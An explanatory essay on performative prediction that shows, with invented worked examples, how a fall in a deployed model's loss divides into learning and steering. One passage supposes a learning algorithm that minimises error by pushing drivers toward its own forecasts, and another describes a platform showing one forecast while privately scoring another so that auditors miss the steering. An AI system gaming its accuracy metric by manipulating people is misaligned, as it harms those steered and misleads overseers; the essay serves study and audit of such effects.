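# Separating accuracy gains from steering gains when predictions change what they predict

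## How can a model predict well by changing what it predicts?

In performative prediction, also called decision-dependent prediction, deploying a model changes the data later used to judge it. This happens when people react to a forecast, or when a bank, hospital or website uses a forecast to decide how to treat them. The model may have a low error because it describes people well, or because its deployment made people behave as it predicted or made them easier to predict in general. Either cause can produce the same measured error.

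Ordinary supervised learning, the standard way to build a predictive model from examples, assumes that the model does not change what it predicts. Each example pairs some features x (an applicant's income and payment history) with an outcome y (whether the applicant repaid). The theory assumes that all examples come from one fixed probability distribution D. A loss function scores each prediction, often as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Training looks for the parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the model, that give the lowest average loss on D. Because D is fixed, the choice of θ does not affect it. This assumption is safe in astronomy, which *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) uses as its contrast case.

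A model can appear accurate partly because its predictions make the predicted outcome more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model assigns a loan applicant an elevated risk of default. The bank responds by charging a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank later checks its forecasts, some of the defaults that confirm them are ones it helped cause.

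*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) describes a video platform that predicts how long each viewer will watch each channel, because watch time brings in advertising money. Better predictions help the platform find the right videos. It could also reward creators for making videos that resemble their earlier ones, so that audiences become more predictable, or it could recommend addictive material that keeps viewers watching.

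### Why the model appears twice

Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed distribution D with a distribution map, written D(θ): the rule that gives the data distribution arising when model θ is deployed. The quantity of interest is then the performative risk, the expected loss of a model on the data its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z = (x, y) drawn from D(θ).

Here θ affects both the loss ℓ, by changing the predictions, and the distribution, by changing the population being predicted. To separate these two effects, let R(φ, θ) be the expected loss of model θ on data that arise when model φ is deployed. Performative risk is R(θ, θ), where the deployed and evaluated models are the same.

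A firm can therefore lower its performative risk by finding a θ that fits the present data better or by moving the population to a distribution on which the loss is smaller. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls the first learning and the second steering. Adding and subtracting one term gives a formula that splits a fall in loss into these two parts, although the split depends on which model φ is used for comparison.

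The map assumes that deploying the same model at two different dates gives the same distribution, so the basic framework leaves out every change that the model did not cause. This matters for measurement because real before-and-after comparisons include such outside drift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives population ageing as an example in medical data.

### A worked case

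Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a biased coin, and the same algebra applies to a video platform. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Half of the viewers are fans of a genre and half are not, and the model predicts whether each will watch a recommended video. If the model gives everyone a 50% chance, 65% of the fans watch and 35% of the others do. The platform displays a video more prominently to people with a high predicted chance. Each percentage point that the model adds to a group's prediction above 50% raises the group's actual rate by a quarter of a point, and each point below 50% lowers it by as much. The model is symmetric: where it predicts 50% plus θ for fans, it predicts 50% minus θ for the rest. With squared loss,

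R(φ, θ) = 0.25 − 2(0.15 + 0.25φ)θ + θ², and so PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.3θ + 0.5θ².

| Model | Predicted share of fans who watch | Actual share after deployment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat forecast (θ = 0) | 50% | 65% | 0.250 |
| Trained on data from the flat forecast (θ = 0.15) | 65% | 68.75% | 0.216 |
| Performatively stable (θ = 0.2) | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Performatively optimal (θ = 0.3) | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |

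Training on the old data gives a forecast of 65%. Once that model is live, prominent display raises the fans' rate to 68.75%, so the forecast is out of date. Repeated retraining moves the forecast to 68.75%, then to about 69.7%, and it eventually settles at 70%. The model is then performatively stable, meaning that it has the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining does not change it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to such a point when the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a clear bottom) and the data do not react too strongly to the model.

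The performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which includes the model's effect on the data. In this example, it predicts that 80% of fans will watch when only 72.5% do, and retraining would lower that forecast. It still performs best because its exaggerated forecasts make fans more likely to watch and the others less likely, and lopsided behaviour is easier to predict than behaviour near an even split. Here the gain in predictability outweighs the loss from being wrong by 7.5 points. A firm that chose its model purely by live accuracy would therefore have a reason to exaggerate its forecasts.

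Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic's tutorial uses a variant that removes learning. Suppose fans and non-fans start out identical, with half of each group watching, and behaviour follows the forecast by three quarters of a point per point (again a figure chosen for illustration). The flat 50% forecast is now stable and exactly right on average, and its risk is 0.25. A model that forecasts 100% for one group and 0% for the other produces viewing rates of 87.5% and 12.5%, and its risk is 0.125. This halves the error, even though before deployment the features held no information about who would watch. Repeated retraining would undo the gain by shrinking the forecasts back towards 50%, where risk is highest.

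In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of all available models, even when the loss is well behaved. They compare such a model to a speaker in an echo chamber, who hears nothing that contradicts him.

### Optimising before and after the response

Hardt and colleagues call training on existing data *ex-ante* optimisation, as in the second row of the table. *Ex-post* optimisation means choosing a model by its loss after people have responded to it. This requires information about populations that do not exist yet. A firm can get that information by showing different versions of the system to randomly chosen users (A/B tests) or by building an explicit model of D(θ). A/B tests need many deployments, while a model of the response needs fewer but its accuracy depends on its assumptions.

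A team can steer its users through ex-post optimisation without intending to. If it tries several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the lowest live error, it is selecting partly on how each version changed users. How much ex-post optimisation can gain over ex-ante training depends on how much the firm can change its users, which Hardt and colleagues call performative power.

### What moves, and in which direction

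A deployed model can change people's outcomes while their features stay the same. For example, an applicant charged a higher interest rate has the same credit history but is more likely to default. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) introduced the term "outcome performativity" for cases where only the outcomes change. A model can also change the features. When a government allocates benefits by a poverty score, people adapt the characteristics that enter the score. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a hospital triage system may alter which patients arrive without changing the link between symptoms and illness. Many real systems change both outcomes and features, so an analyst who holds features constant when comparing two periods will miss the part of the change that comes through the features.

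Predictions can also be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. A prediction that a viewer will like a video is self-fulfilling if it leads the platform to display the video prominently. A forecast of light traffic is self-defeating because drivers who see it switch to the quiet road. A prediction that a patient is likely to be readmitted is also self-defeating if the hospital uses it to arrange follow-up care. Steering therefore does not always lower the error. The readmission model may look less accurate because it helped the hospital prevent readmissions.

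### Public forecasts and the 1954 answer

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the activity it described. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing on election polls, replied with a fixed-point argument.

A hypothetical candidate would win 60% of the vote if no forecast were published, but loses a quarter of a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%, because supporters grow complacent. A published forecast of 60% would be wrong, since the candidate would get 57.5%, but a forecast of 58% would come true. Work published in 1954 showed that a self-consistent forecast like this must exist whenever the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast.

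To find a forecast that stays correct once it is published, however, the forecaster has to know how the public will respond, including how far it will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this is demanding. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

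Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, used current tools to revisit the older debate over whether a forecast can come true after publication, for the case where only outcomes respond to predictions. He showed that a learner that observes the results of its own deployments can efficiently find calibrated predictions, meaning that they match outcomes on average, including within groups and at each level of the forecast. This holds even when the response is discontinuous, because the model may randomise its predictions. But a predictor can pass all of these calibration tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The older debate did not ask whether a different forecast would have made outcomes more predictable, in which case a model could predict better by steering them.

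### Improving the prediction by changing the person

Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, describe steering as a deliberate sales tactic, using a fictitious scenario and offering no evidence that a particular firm has done this. A ride-sharing or social media platform wants to sell driver risk scores to an insurer, and both sides agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the app while driving. The platform predicts this rate for a sample of drivers a week ahead. During the week it sends each driver more or fewer notifications to push actual use towards the prediction, then shows the insurer how accurate the scores were. An algorithm that learns by trial and error could do the same if someone set it to minimise prediction error, possibly without noticing that it would steer drivers. Drivers scored as dangerous would become more dangerous,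 which is the opposite of what the insurer wants.

For people with given features, they write the expected squared error after the push as

noise under the push + (average effect of the push + bias)² + variance of the trained model,

where bias is the true average minus the average prediction. Suppose drivers of a certain type use the app for 20% of their driving time and the model predicts 26%. The bias is −6 points, and a push that raises use by 6 points cancels it. Any push upwards of less than 12 points reduces the error, provided the noise does not grow. A push that also makes drivers more alike lowers the error further. A poor model can in this way look like a good one.

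The formula treats the push as fixed while the trained model varies from one training sample to another. A platform that steers outcomes toward each individual prediction would also offset some of that variance, so the formula probably understates how much error the platform could hide.

The insurer would discover the scheme only after buying scores for drivers whom nobody had pushed. Shmueli and Tafti argue that an ordinary A/B test by the customer would not reveal it earlier, because random assignment spreads the manipulated drivers evenly over both arms and their effect cancels out in the comparison. They also think it unlikely that anyone could calculate the accuracy without manipulation from the displayed accuracy. The platform can estimate the average effect of its push, but the model's bias and the original noise are much harder to recover.

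### The outcomes nobody observed

Working back in this way is a causal problem. In statistics, a potential outcome is what would happen to a given person under a given action, whether or not anyone takes that action. A viewer has one watch time under the present recommender and another under its replacement, and the platform can observe only one of them at a time. The distribution map collects these potential outcomes over a whole population, with D(θ) describing the data that would arise if the firm set its model to θ. A causal quantity is identified when the available data and stated assumptions together determine it uniquely.

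In the worked case, suppose the platform replaces the flat forecast with the 65% model and wants to know how many fans the new display persuaded. It needs to compare the 68.75% who watched with the share who would have watched under the flat forecast. If it kept a random group of viewers on the flat forecast, the 65% of that group who watched provides the comparison, assuming viewers in one group do not influence those in the other. If it switched everyone at once, it can use last month's 65% only if nothing else changed in between.

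## How can a fall in loss be divided between better prediction and changed outcomes?

To work out how much of the fall in error came from the new display persuading fans, an analyst needs more than the number of fans it persuaded. The analyst needs the error the new model would have made on the population as it stood under the old one, which no live system reports. In the notation already introduced, this loss is R(φ, θ), where φ is the baseline model and θ is the new one.

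Hardt and colleagues put this quantity at the centre of the following identity, which holds for any φ:

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

The term outside the bracket, R(φ, θ), is the new model's loss on the baseline's data. The bracket is the change in that loss once people have responded to the new model. Hardt and colleagues call the identity a tautology because R(φ, θ) cancels for any φ, so people can only dispute how to interpret its terms.

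The identity describes a level of risk, while a firm usually wants to explain a fall. Subtracting both sides from the baseline's own performative risk, R(φ, φ), gives three gains:

- total gain = R(φ, φ) − R(θ, θ)
- learning gain = R(φ, φ) − R(φ, θ)
- steering gain = R(φ, θ) − R(θ, θ)

The learning gain compares two models on the same data, and the steering gain compares the same model on two sets of data. They add up to the total fall in loss, and either can be negative.

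If no earlier model was in use, the baseline data show what people did without a forecast, but computing R(φ, φ) still requires a prediction to score, such as 50% for everyone. The choice of this default affects the learning gain but not the steering gain, which depends on φ only through the data.

### The four losses in the platform example

Perdomo and colleagues built their biased coin from two numbers, and the video platform fits the same form. Let X be +1 for a fan of the genre and −1 for anyone else, with half the viewers in each group. Let Y be 1 if the viewer watches. When the platform deploys model φ,

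P(Y = 1 | X) = 1/2 + (μ + εφ)X,

and model θ predicts 1/2 + θX. Here μ is the difference that exists without any help from the forecast, and ε is the number of points by which behaviour moves for each point of forecast. The response stays at ε = 0.25. To get rounder figures, which are again invented, μ rises from 0.15 to 0.2, so under the flat forecast 70% of fans watch and 30% of the others do.

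The loss follows in two steps. If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². Write m for μ + εφ. For a fan, p = 1/2 + m and q = 1/2 + θ, so p(1 − p) = 1/4 − m² and p − q = m − θ. The sum is

R(φ, θ) = 1/4 − m² + (m − θ)² = 1/4 − 2(μ + εφ)θ + θ².

By symmetry, the expression is the same for viewers who are not fans, so it is also the average over all viewers. Setting φ = θ gives the performative risk, 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4. That model predicts that 90% of fans will watch, and 80% do.

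| | Scored with the flat forecast (θ = 0) | Scored with the optimal model (θ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers under the flat forecast | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Viewers under the optimal model | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Replacing the flat forecast with the optimal model cuts the live loss from 0.25 to 0.17, a total gain of 0.08. The learning gain is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 and the steering gain is 0.25 − 0.17 = 0.08, so on this accounting the whole improvement came from changing the viewers.

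The learning gain is zero even though the new model contains correct information about fans. It predicts that 90% of fans will watch, but 70% of fans among the original viewers do, so it is 20 points too high. The flat forecast was 20 points too low, and squared loss penalises the two errors equally. A forecast of 70% would have had a learning gain of 0.04 on the original viewers. By exaggerating, the optimal model misses that 0.04, but its loss then falls by more than 0.04 when viewers respond to the forecast.

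### Which change comes first

The identity changes the model first and the population second, but the algebra also lets an analyst change the population first, evaluate the old model on it, and then switch to the new model. In that order, the population step contributes R(φ, φ) − R(θ, φ), and the model step contributes R(θ, φ) − R(θ, θ).

In the example, the population step now accounts for 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 of the fall in loss. Each outcome is either 0 or 1, so a forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whatever viewers do. The model step accounts for 0.25 − 0.17 = 0.08. The models and populations are the same as before, but the 0.08 is now counted as learning instead of steering.

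Changing the model first measures how much better the new model would have predicted people whose behaviour it had not changed. Changing the population first measures how much the old model's loss would have fallen just because people changed. The remaining 0.08 in that order is how much the loss would rise if the platform kept the new display, and hence the new behaviour, but went back to the flat forecast for its predictions.

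In this model, the two orders give results that differ by 2ε(θ − φ)², whatever the baseline. The difference is 0.08 for the jump from 0 to 0.4, but only 0.00125 for a small update from 0.30 to 0.35. The choice of order therefore matters most when people respond strongly and the firm makes a large change, which is also when an outsider is most likely to ask about steering.

One solution is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that credits each contributor with the average of what it adds over every order in which the contributors could be added. With a model change and a population change there are only two orders, so each contributor gets (0 + 0.08)/2 = 0.04. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends this rule for a banking problem with the same structure. A bank that runs its stress-test or loan-loss forecast twice, with several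 inputs changed in between, usually replaces the inputs one at a time and records how the forecast moves. These movements always add up to the full difference between the two runs, but the amount credited to each input depends on the order of replacement. Averaging over all orders removes that dependence and keeps the total the same.

However, the average doesn't describe any population or model that could exist, so it can't be used to answer either of the questions above. It is a rule for sharing credit between contributors when there is no reason to put one of them first.

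Another option is to report the joint effect separately instead of assigning it to either cause. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, splits a change in any quantity f(x, y) into the effect of changing x alone, the effect of changing y alone, and an interaction that appears only when both change. She uses the example of instant coffee, which requires both powder and water. A two-part scheme has to credit the drinker's pleasure to whichever was added last. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a three-part version for regression models, also with an interaction component.

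With f as R, x as the deployed model and y as the evaluated one, the platform's gain of 0.08 comes entirely from the interaction. The new model alone and the new population alone each contribute 0. The exaggerated forecast lowers the loss only because viewers moved, and their move lowers it only because the forecast anticipated it. This split is the most informative one for this case, but it doesn't give a single figure for steering.

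### Wage gaps and hospital deaths

Demographers and labour economists faced this difficulty decades ago. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two populations' rates into components, and in 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each used a similar decomposition to study wage gaps. Suppose one hospital has a higher death rate than another. Its patients may have been sicker on arrival, or it may treat equally sick patients less well. To separate the two causes, the analyst applies one hospital's relation between risk factors and death to the other hospital's patients and compares the resulting hypothetical death rate with the actual rates. The answer depends on which hospital's relation the analyst uses, a dependence known as the index number problem.

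Economists have known since Oaxaca's original paper that a decomposition can depend on which group is the reference. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) measured how often the choice of reference reverses the conclusion rather than only changing the number. They decomposed the difference in death rates between men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care records, once with women as the reference and once with men. With linear regression, at least one component changed sign in 27 subsets. With TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tabular data that is more flexible than linear regression, this happened in 76. Many of these reversals involved small and noisy components, and counting only those significant at the 5% level leaves 2 for linear regression and 19 for TabPFN.

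In one subset, patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men died 3.5 percentage points more often than women, and the part of this gap explained by measurements taken at admission changes sign with the choice of reference group. With women as the reference, the measurements explain 2.1 points, which suggests that men arrived in a worse state. With men as the reference, they explain −0.7 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A doctor would look into what happens to men before admission if given the first result, but probably not if given the second.

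Sign reversals can also occur in the performative setting. In the earlier variant where fans and non-fans start out identical (μ = 0, ε = 0.75), forecasts of 100% and 0% cut the loss from 0.25 to 0.125. Changing the model first gives a learning gain of −0.25 and a steering gain of +0.375, while changing the population first gives +0.125 and 0. Averaging the two orders gives a learning gain of −0.0625 and a steering gain of +0.1875.

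Quintero and colleagues object to Shapley averaging because, when a component is negative in one direction and positive in the other, the mean hides the difference in sign, which they consider the most important fact. They advise reporting both directions and see no general reason to treat one hospital as the natural starting point.

The case for choosing an order is stronger for a deployed model than for a wage gap, because a deployment has a before and an after. The baseline is the population that existed before deployment. In the variant, that population contained nothing to learn, so counting 0.125 as learning credits the model with a pattern that its own deployment created. If the question is how much better the firm got at predicting people as they were, the model should change first. The reverse figure is still worth reporting beside it, because a wide gap between the two indicates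 that most of the gain is joint.

### Methods that explain a change in performance

Machine-learning researchers have related tools for finding out why a model does worse in one place than another. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia, which is right 70% of the time there but 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland may have more people whose employment is hard to predict, or similar people may have different chances of holding a job in the two states. The method first compares the states on the kinds of people common to both, which isolates the change in outcomes, and then attributes the rest of the drop to differences in who lives there.

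The model stays fixed, so the method has no learning term. It breaks down the change that corresponds to the steering gain, which is the difference between the new model's loss on the old population and its loss on the new one. An analyst could use it to find out whether deployment changed who shows up or what the same people do. In the platform example, deployment changed only what people do, because the share of fans stays the same.

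The order problem arises again when the change in population is itself divided. Cai and colleagues measure part of that change under the old outcomes and part under the new ones, and say that the distinction between the parts can be "somewhat arbitrary". *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) connects this approach to the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which also separates a shift in features from a shift in outcomes given the features.

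Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values for the same purpose and add a warning that also applies to steering. Suppose a model predicts that y is half of x, and the average of both variables rises from 0 to 2. Perhaps x causes y and something raised x, or perhaps y causes x and something raised y. The model's squared error rises by exactly 1 in both cases, so the error alone doesn't show whether to attribute the change to x or to y. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the analyst to first supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which.

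In performative prediction, an analyst who writes the new data as the distribution map D(θ) assumes that deployment caused the whole difference between the two populations. If a popular new series came out in the same month as the deployment, its effect on viewing is counted in the steering gain unless the comparison removes it.

### Avoidable error and noise

Another division, already contained in the derivation above, looks at each deployment separately, so it does not depend on any order. The term (m − θ)² is the loss that the best available model for the deployment's population would avoid. The term 1/4 − m² is noise, the error that remains even when the forecast for each group is exactly right.

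Under the flat forecast, the avoidable error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the noise is 0.21. Under the optimal model, the avoidable error is (0.3 − 0.4)² = 0.01 and the noise is 0.16. The total gain of 0.08 therefore consists of a 0.03 fall in avoidable error and a 0.05 fall in noise. The avoidable error measures how far each model is from the best one for its own viewers, and the fall in noise measures how much more predictable those viewers have become.

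*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) defines the general version of avoidable error, called "performative excess risk", as the loss of a deployed model on the data it has shifted, minus the lowest loss that any model in the same class could reach on those data. The remaining 0.01 is not peculiar to the example, because a performatively optimal model need not be the best model for the data it produces, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out.

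The fall in avoidable error came from steering rather than learning, as did the fall in noise. On the original viewers, the optimal model had an avoidable error of 0.04, the same as the flat forecast it replaced. That error fell to 0.01 because fans moved from 70% to 80%, closer to the 90% that the model had predicted for them. Of the 0.08 steering gain, 0.03 came from behaviour moving towards the forecast and 0.05 from behaviour moving away from an even split, which reduced the noise. Shmueli and Tafti's formula for the insurer's driver scores has the same structure, with one term for a push that cancels the model's bias and another for the noise that remains under the push.

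The learning gain exactly equals the reduction in avoidable error on the baseline's data. Noise depends on the population, not the model, so it cancels when two models are evaluated on the same data. The learning gain therefore cannot exceed the baseline model's avoidable error, which is 0.04 for the flat forecast.

How much of the loss counts as noise also depends on which features the model has. If the platform learned which fans had the evening free, some of what is now noise would become predictable, even if no viewer behaved differently. A comparison over time has to hold the features and the class of models fixed, or it will attribute the gain from a new data source to a change in people's behavior.

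The optimal model has 0.01 of avoidable error because the platform displays and scores the same number, and exaggerating that number helps in the display but hurts in the score. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies institutions that use a different model for each purpose. It recasts the biased coin as a loan example. A bank shows applicants one model, and they respond to it, but the bank makes its decisions with another. The bank can then actually obtain the loss R(φ, θ) with φ different from θ, which is hypothetical in the ordinary setting.

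The platform would arrange the display as though the forecasts were 100% and 0%, while privately predicting 82.5% and 17.5%, which match what viewers then do. The avoidable error is zero and the loss is about 0.144, compared with 0.17 for the best single model. The steering gain accounts for 0.081 of the total gain of about 0.106. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the private forecasts would find them perfectly calibrated and see no sign that the display had been pushing viewers.

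### How the baseline changes the answer

So far the baseline has been the flat forecast. Most firms instead compare each release with the previous one, which changes how the fall in loss is divided even when the start and end points stay the same.

Suppose the platform raises θ from 0 to 0.4 in several equal steps, lets viewers respond fully after each one, and adds up the gains it records.

| Number of releases | Sum of learning gains | Sum of steering gains |
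|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Very many | approaches 0.04 | approaches 0.04 |

The total fall in loss is 0.08 in every row. With frequent releases, each new model meets viewers whom the previous release has already moved, so part of the effect of earlier steering is counted as learning. A firm that ships weekly can therefore truthfully report more learning than a firm that makes the same change once a year. As releases become more frequent, the learning and steering shares each approach 0.04. This matches the Shapley average, but only because the model here is simple, and it may not hold elsewhere.

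The previous release is a sensible baseline for an engineer deciding whether to ship. It is a poor baseline for judging how a system has changed its users over five years, because each comparison starts with users whom earlier releases have already changed. A comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the display without personal forecasts, includes those earlier changes, but the old population becomes harder to reconstruct every year.

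The split also depends on which improvement the analyst is trying to explain. Ordinary training on the flat forecast's data gives θ = 0.2, a forecast of 70% for fans. Once deployed, that model has a loss of 0.19, a gain of 0.06, of which 0.04 is learning and 0.02 is steering that the team did not plan. Choosing the model by its live loss, which includes people's response, lowers the loss by a further 0.02. Hardt and colleagues bound this further gain by the firm's performative power, the largest average change it can cause in people's data. Low performative power would also limit the unplanned steering from ordinary training. If no available model can change people's data much, the populations before and after deployment are similar, and so is the new model's loss on each, provided that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the loss.

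### When the baseline is stable

One kind of baseline removes most of the ambiguity. If φ is performatively stable, then by definition no available θ has a lower loss on φ's own data:

R(φ, φ) ≤ R(φ, θ).

If the baseline φ is stable, the learning gain, R(φ, φ) − R(φ, θ), cannot be positive. The steering gain is therefore at least as large as the total gain, and any improvement in live loss over the baseline is due to steering. This follows from the definition of stability alone, without any assumption about the shape of the loss or the strength of people's response.

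In the example, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.267. It forecasts about 77% for fans, and that forecast comes true. Its loss is 0.179, all of it noise. The closed formulas that Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues derive for their loan version give the same 0.179, and 0.17 for the optimum. On the stable model's viewers, the optimal model has a loss of 0.197. Moving to the optimum therefore gives a learning gain of −0.018 and a steering gain of +0.027, for a total of 0.009 after rounding. The optimal model forecasts less accurately for the platform's existing viewers, but has a lower loss on the viewers that result from deploying it.

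This is useful in practice because many firms retrain constantly. Suppose a team has retrained until its model no longer changes, then tries a dozen variants on live traffic and keeps the one with the lowest error. If the variants use the same features and come from the same class of models, they can at best match the old model on the data the team started from, so any true improvement must come from the effect on users. The team may mistake that improvement for better prediction.

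Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a firm can test the premise of stability by collecting data under present conditions, training a new model on them, and seeing whether it beats the model in use. If the model in use is only nearly stable, the test still gives an upper limit on the learning gain. For example, if retraining would cut the loss on present data by 0.002, the learning gain from any available replacement is at most 0.002.

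The result can fail to apply for three reasons. Random error in a finite test can produce an apparent gain, outside events can change behaviour between two measurements, and the new model may belong to a larger class than the one in which the baseline was stable. As an example of the third, suppose that the 77% viewing rate among fans is an average of 67% for weekday fans and 87% for weekend fans, and that the rates for other viewers are also 10 points below and above their own average. A model that uses the day of the week then has a loss lower by 0.1² = 0.01 on the same viewing records. The new feature has produced a real learning gain over a stable baseline.

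The result also depends on changing the model first. In the variant where fans and non-fans start out identical, the flat forecast is stable, but the reverse order still gives a learning gain of 0.125. Averaging the two orders also loses the guarantee.

### Intention, harm and gaming

Because the steering gain is a difference between two losses, it doesn't show why the data changed. Shmueli and Tafti observe that a platform's team could set a learning algorithm to pull behaviour towards forecasts out of malice, short-sightedness or error. The steering gain would be the same in each case. Steering can also happen without anyone choosing it, as with the steering gain of 0.02 that ordinary training produced on the platform.

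The sign of the steering gain also doesn't show whether the effects were good or bad. Rodemann and colleagues describe job centres that use a model to find people at high risk of long-term unemployment and offer them training. In an invented example, 70% of such a group would stay unemployed without help, and the model predicts this rate correctly. Its squared error for the group would be 0.21. If training then brings the rate down to 50%, the error rises to 0.29 because 20 more people in every hundred found work, and the steering gain is −0.08. On the video platform, a steering gain of +0.08 went with fans watching more and other viewers watching less. The squared error would be the same whether viewers were glad of this or regretted the hours they spent watching.

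The steering gain can be near zero even when predictions change what people do. Under the flat forecast, for example, the platform's loss is 0.25 whether 70% or 80% of fans watch.

A positive steering gain can also come from a defence against gaming, where people alter the information a model sees in order to get a better prediction. Shmueli and Tafti distinguish this from a platform changing people's actual behaviour, but both effects enter the same term. For example, suppose half of a lender's applicants always repay and half never do. Before any gaming, those who repay have a savings account and the others do not. The lender's first model therefore predicts 100% repayment for anyone with an account and 0% for anyone without. A fifth of the applicants who never repay then open an account to get a better prediction. They make up a tenth of all applicants, and the model is completely wrong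 about each of them, so its loss is 0.10.

Suppose the lender switches to forecasts of 80% and 20%, which shrinks the advantage of having an account enough that faking one is no longer worthwhile. On the old data, which includes the fakes, the new model's loss is also 0.10, so the learning gain is zero. Once the faking stops, the loss is 0.04. The whole gain of 0.06 is steering, although no applicant became more or less likely to repay.

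## What does performative power measure, and what does it say about steering gains?

A steering gain belongs to one deployment and one loss. Performative power describes the firm: it is the largest average change that the firm could cause in people's data by choosing among a stated set of actions. Hardt and colleagues define it as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], with the sum running over every person u in U.

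U is the set of people, and z(u) is the current data of person u. F is the set of actions open to the firm, usually the models it could deploy now. The potential outcome z_f(u) is that person's data under action f. The function dist measures how far apart two data points are, and E averages over chance. The supremum, sup, is the largest average change that any action in F produces, or the value those changes can approach if no single action reaches it.

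On the video platform, let the data be each viewer's chance of watching, and let the actions be the models from θ = 0 to θ = 0.4. The platform currently uses the flat forecast. The model θ = 0.4 moves everyone furthest, raising fans' chance of watching from 70% to 80% and lowering other viewers' chance from 30% to 20%. Each viewer's chance changes by 10 percentage points, so P = 0.1.

The average effect on viewing is zero because fans gain what the others lose. Power is still 0.1 because distances have no sign, so opposite movements add up instead of cancelling. Apart from this, power is the average treatment effect used in clinical trials, taken for the action with the largest effect. An investigator can estimate the effect of an action without knowing what the firm wants or why people respond as they do.

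### Viewers and creators

The platform has two groups of participants, and measuring its power over one says little about its power over the other.

For viewers, Hardt and colleagues suggest setting z(u) to the time a viewer spends on some genre, such as radical content, and measuring distance as the difference in minutes. Power is then the largest average change in that viewing time that the platform could cause by changing its recommendations. Because it is an average, power depends on which accounts are in U. If half of them never open the recommendations page, power is half what it would be among the accounts that do.

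For creators, the data are features of a channel, such as the length, type or description of its videos, which creators may change to improve their ranking. Suppose channels' average video lengths are spread evenly between 10 and 60 minutes, and creators will add up to 5 minutes to be promoted (figures invented for illustration). The platform currently has no rule on length. If it starts promoting channels above 40 minutes, those between 35 and 40 lengthen their videos to reach the cutoff. They are a tenth of all channels and add 2.5 minutes on average, so the average change over all channels is 0.25 minutes. No other single cutoff would produce a larger average change.

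If the platform can instead set a separate cut for each channel, 5 minutes above that channel's present length, every creator adds 5 minutes and power is 5. The creators are no more willing to change than before, but the larger action set makes power twenty times as great. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model of people who adapt to a classifier, full personalisation gives the firm the most power it can have.

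A firm's action set can also include what it reveals about its model. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues treat disclosing, approximating or obscuring a decision system as ways to exert performative power. A video platform that displays forecasts of 100% and 0% while privately scoring different ones moves viewers by 12.5 points, which raises P from 0.1 to 0.125.

The distance should also match the question. To study the burden on creators, Hardt and colleagues would measure a change by the effort or money it takes to make. To study the effect on the audience, they would measure it by the harm to viewers. For example, five minutes of padding may take a creator almost no effort to add but annoy everyone who watches.

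### A limit on the gain from ex-post optimisation

Let θ_SL be the model that ordinary supervised learning produces from data gathered under some past model φ, and let θ_PO be the performatively optimal model. Hardt and colleagues prove that

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP.

P is the firm's performative power when its actions are all the models it could deploy and the data are all the features and outcomes that enter the loss. L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the data, the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. If P is small, a firm that trains on existing data does almost as well as one that accounts for how people respond to its model.

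A slightly shortened form of their proof writes the gain as three differences:

PR(θ_SL) − PR(θ_PO) = [R(θ_SL, θ_SL) − R(φ, θ_SL)] + [R(φ, θ_SL) − R(φ, θ_PO)] + [R(φ, θ_PO) − R(θ_PO, θ_PO)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because θ_SL has the lowest loss on the data from φ. Each of the other two compares the loss of one model on two populations, so it is at most L times the Wasserstein distance between those populations. That distance is the smallest average distance between partners that we can get by matching each member of one population with a member of the other.

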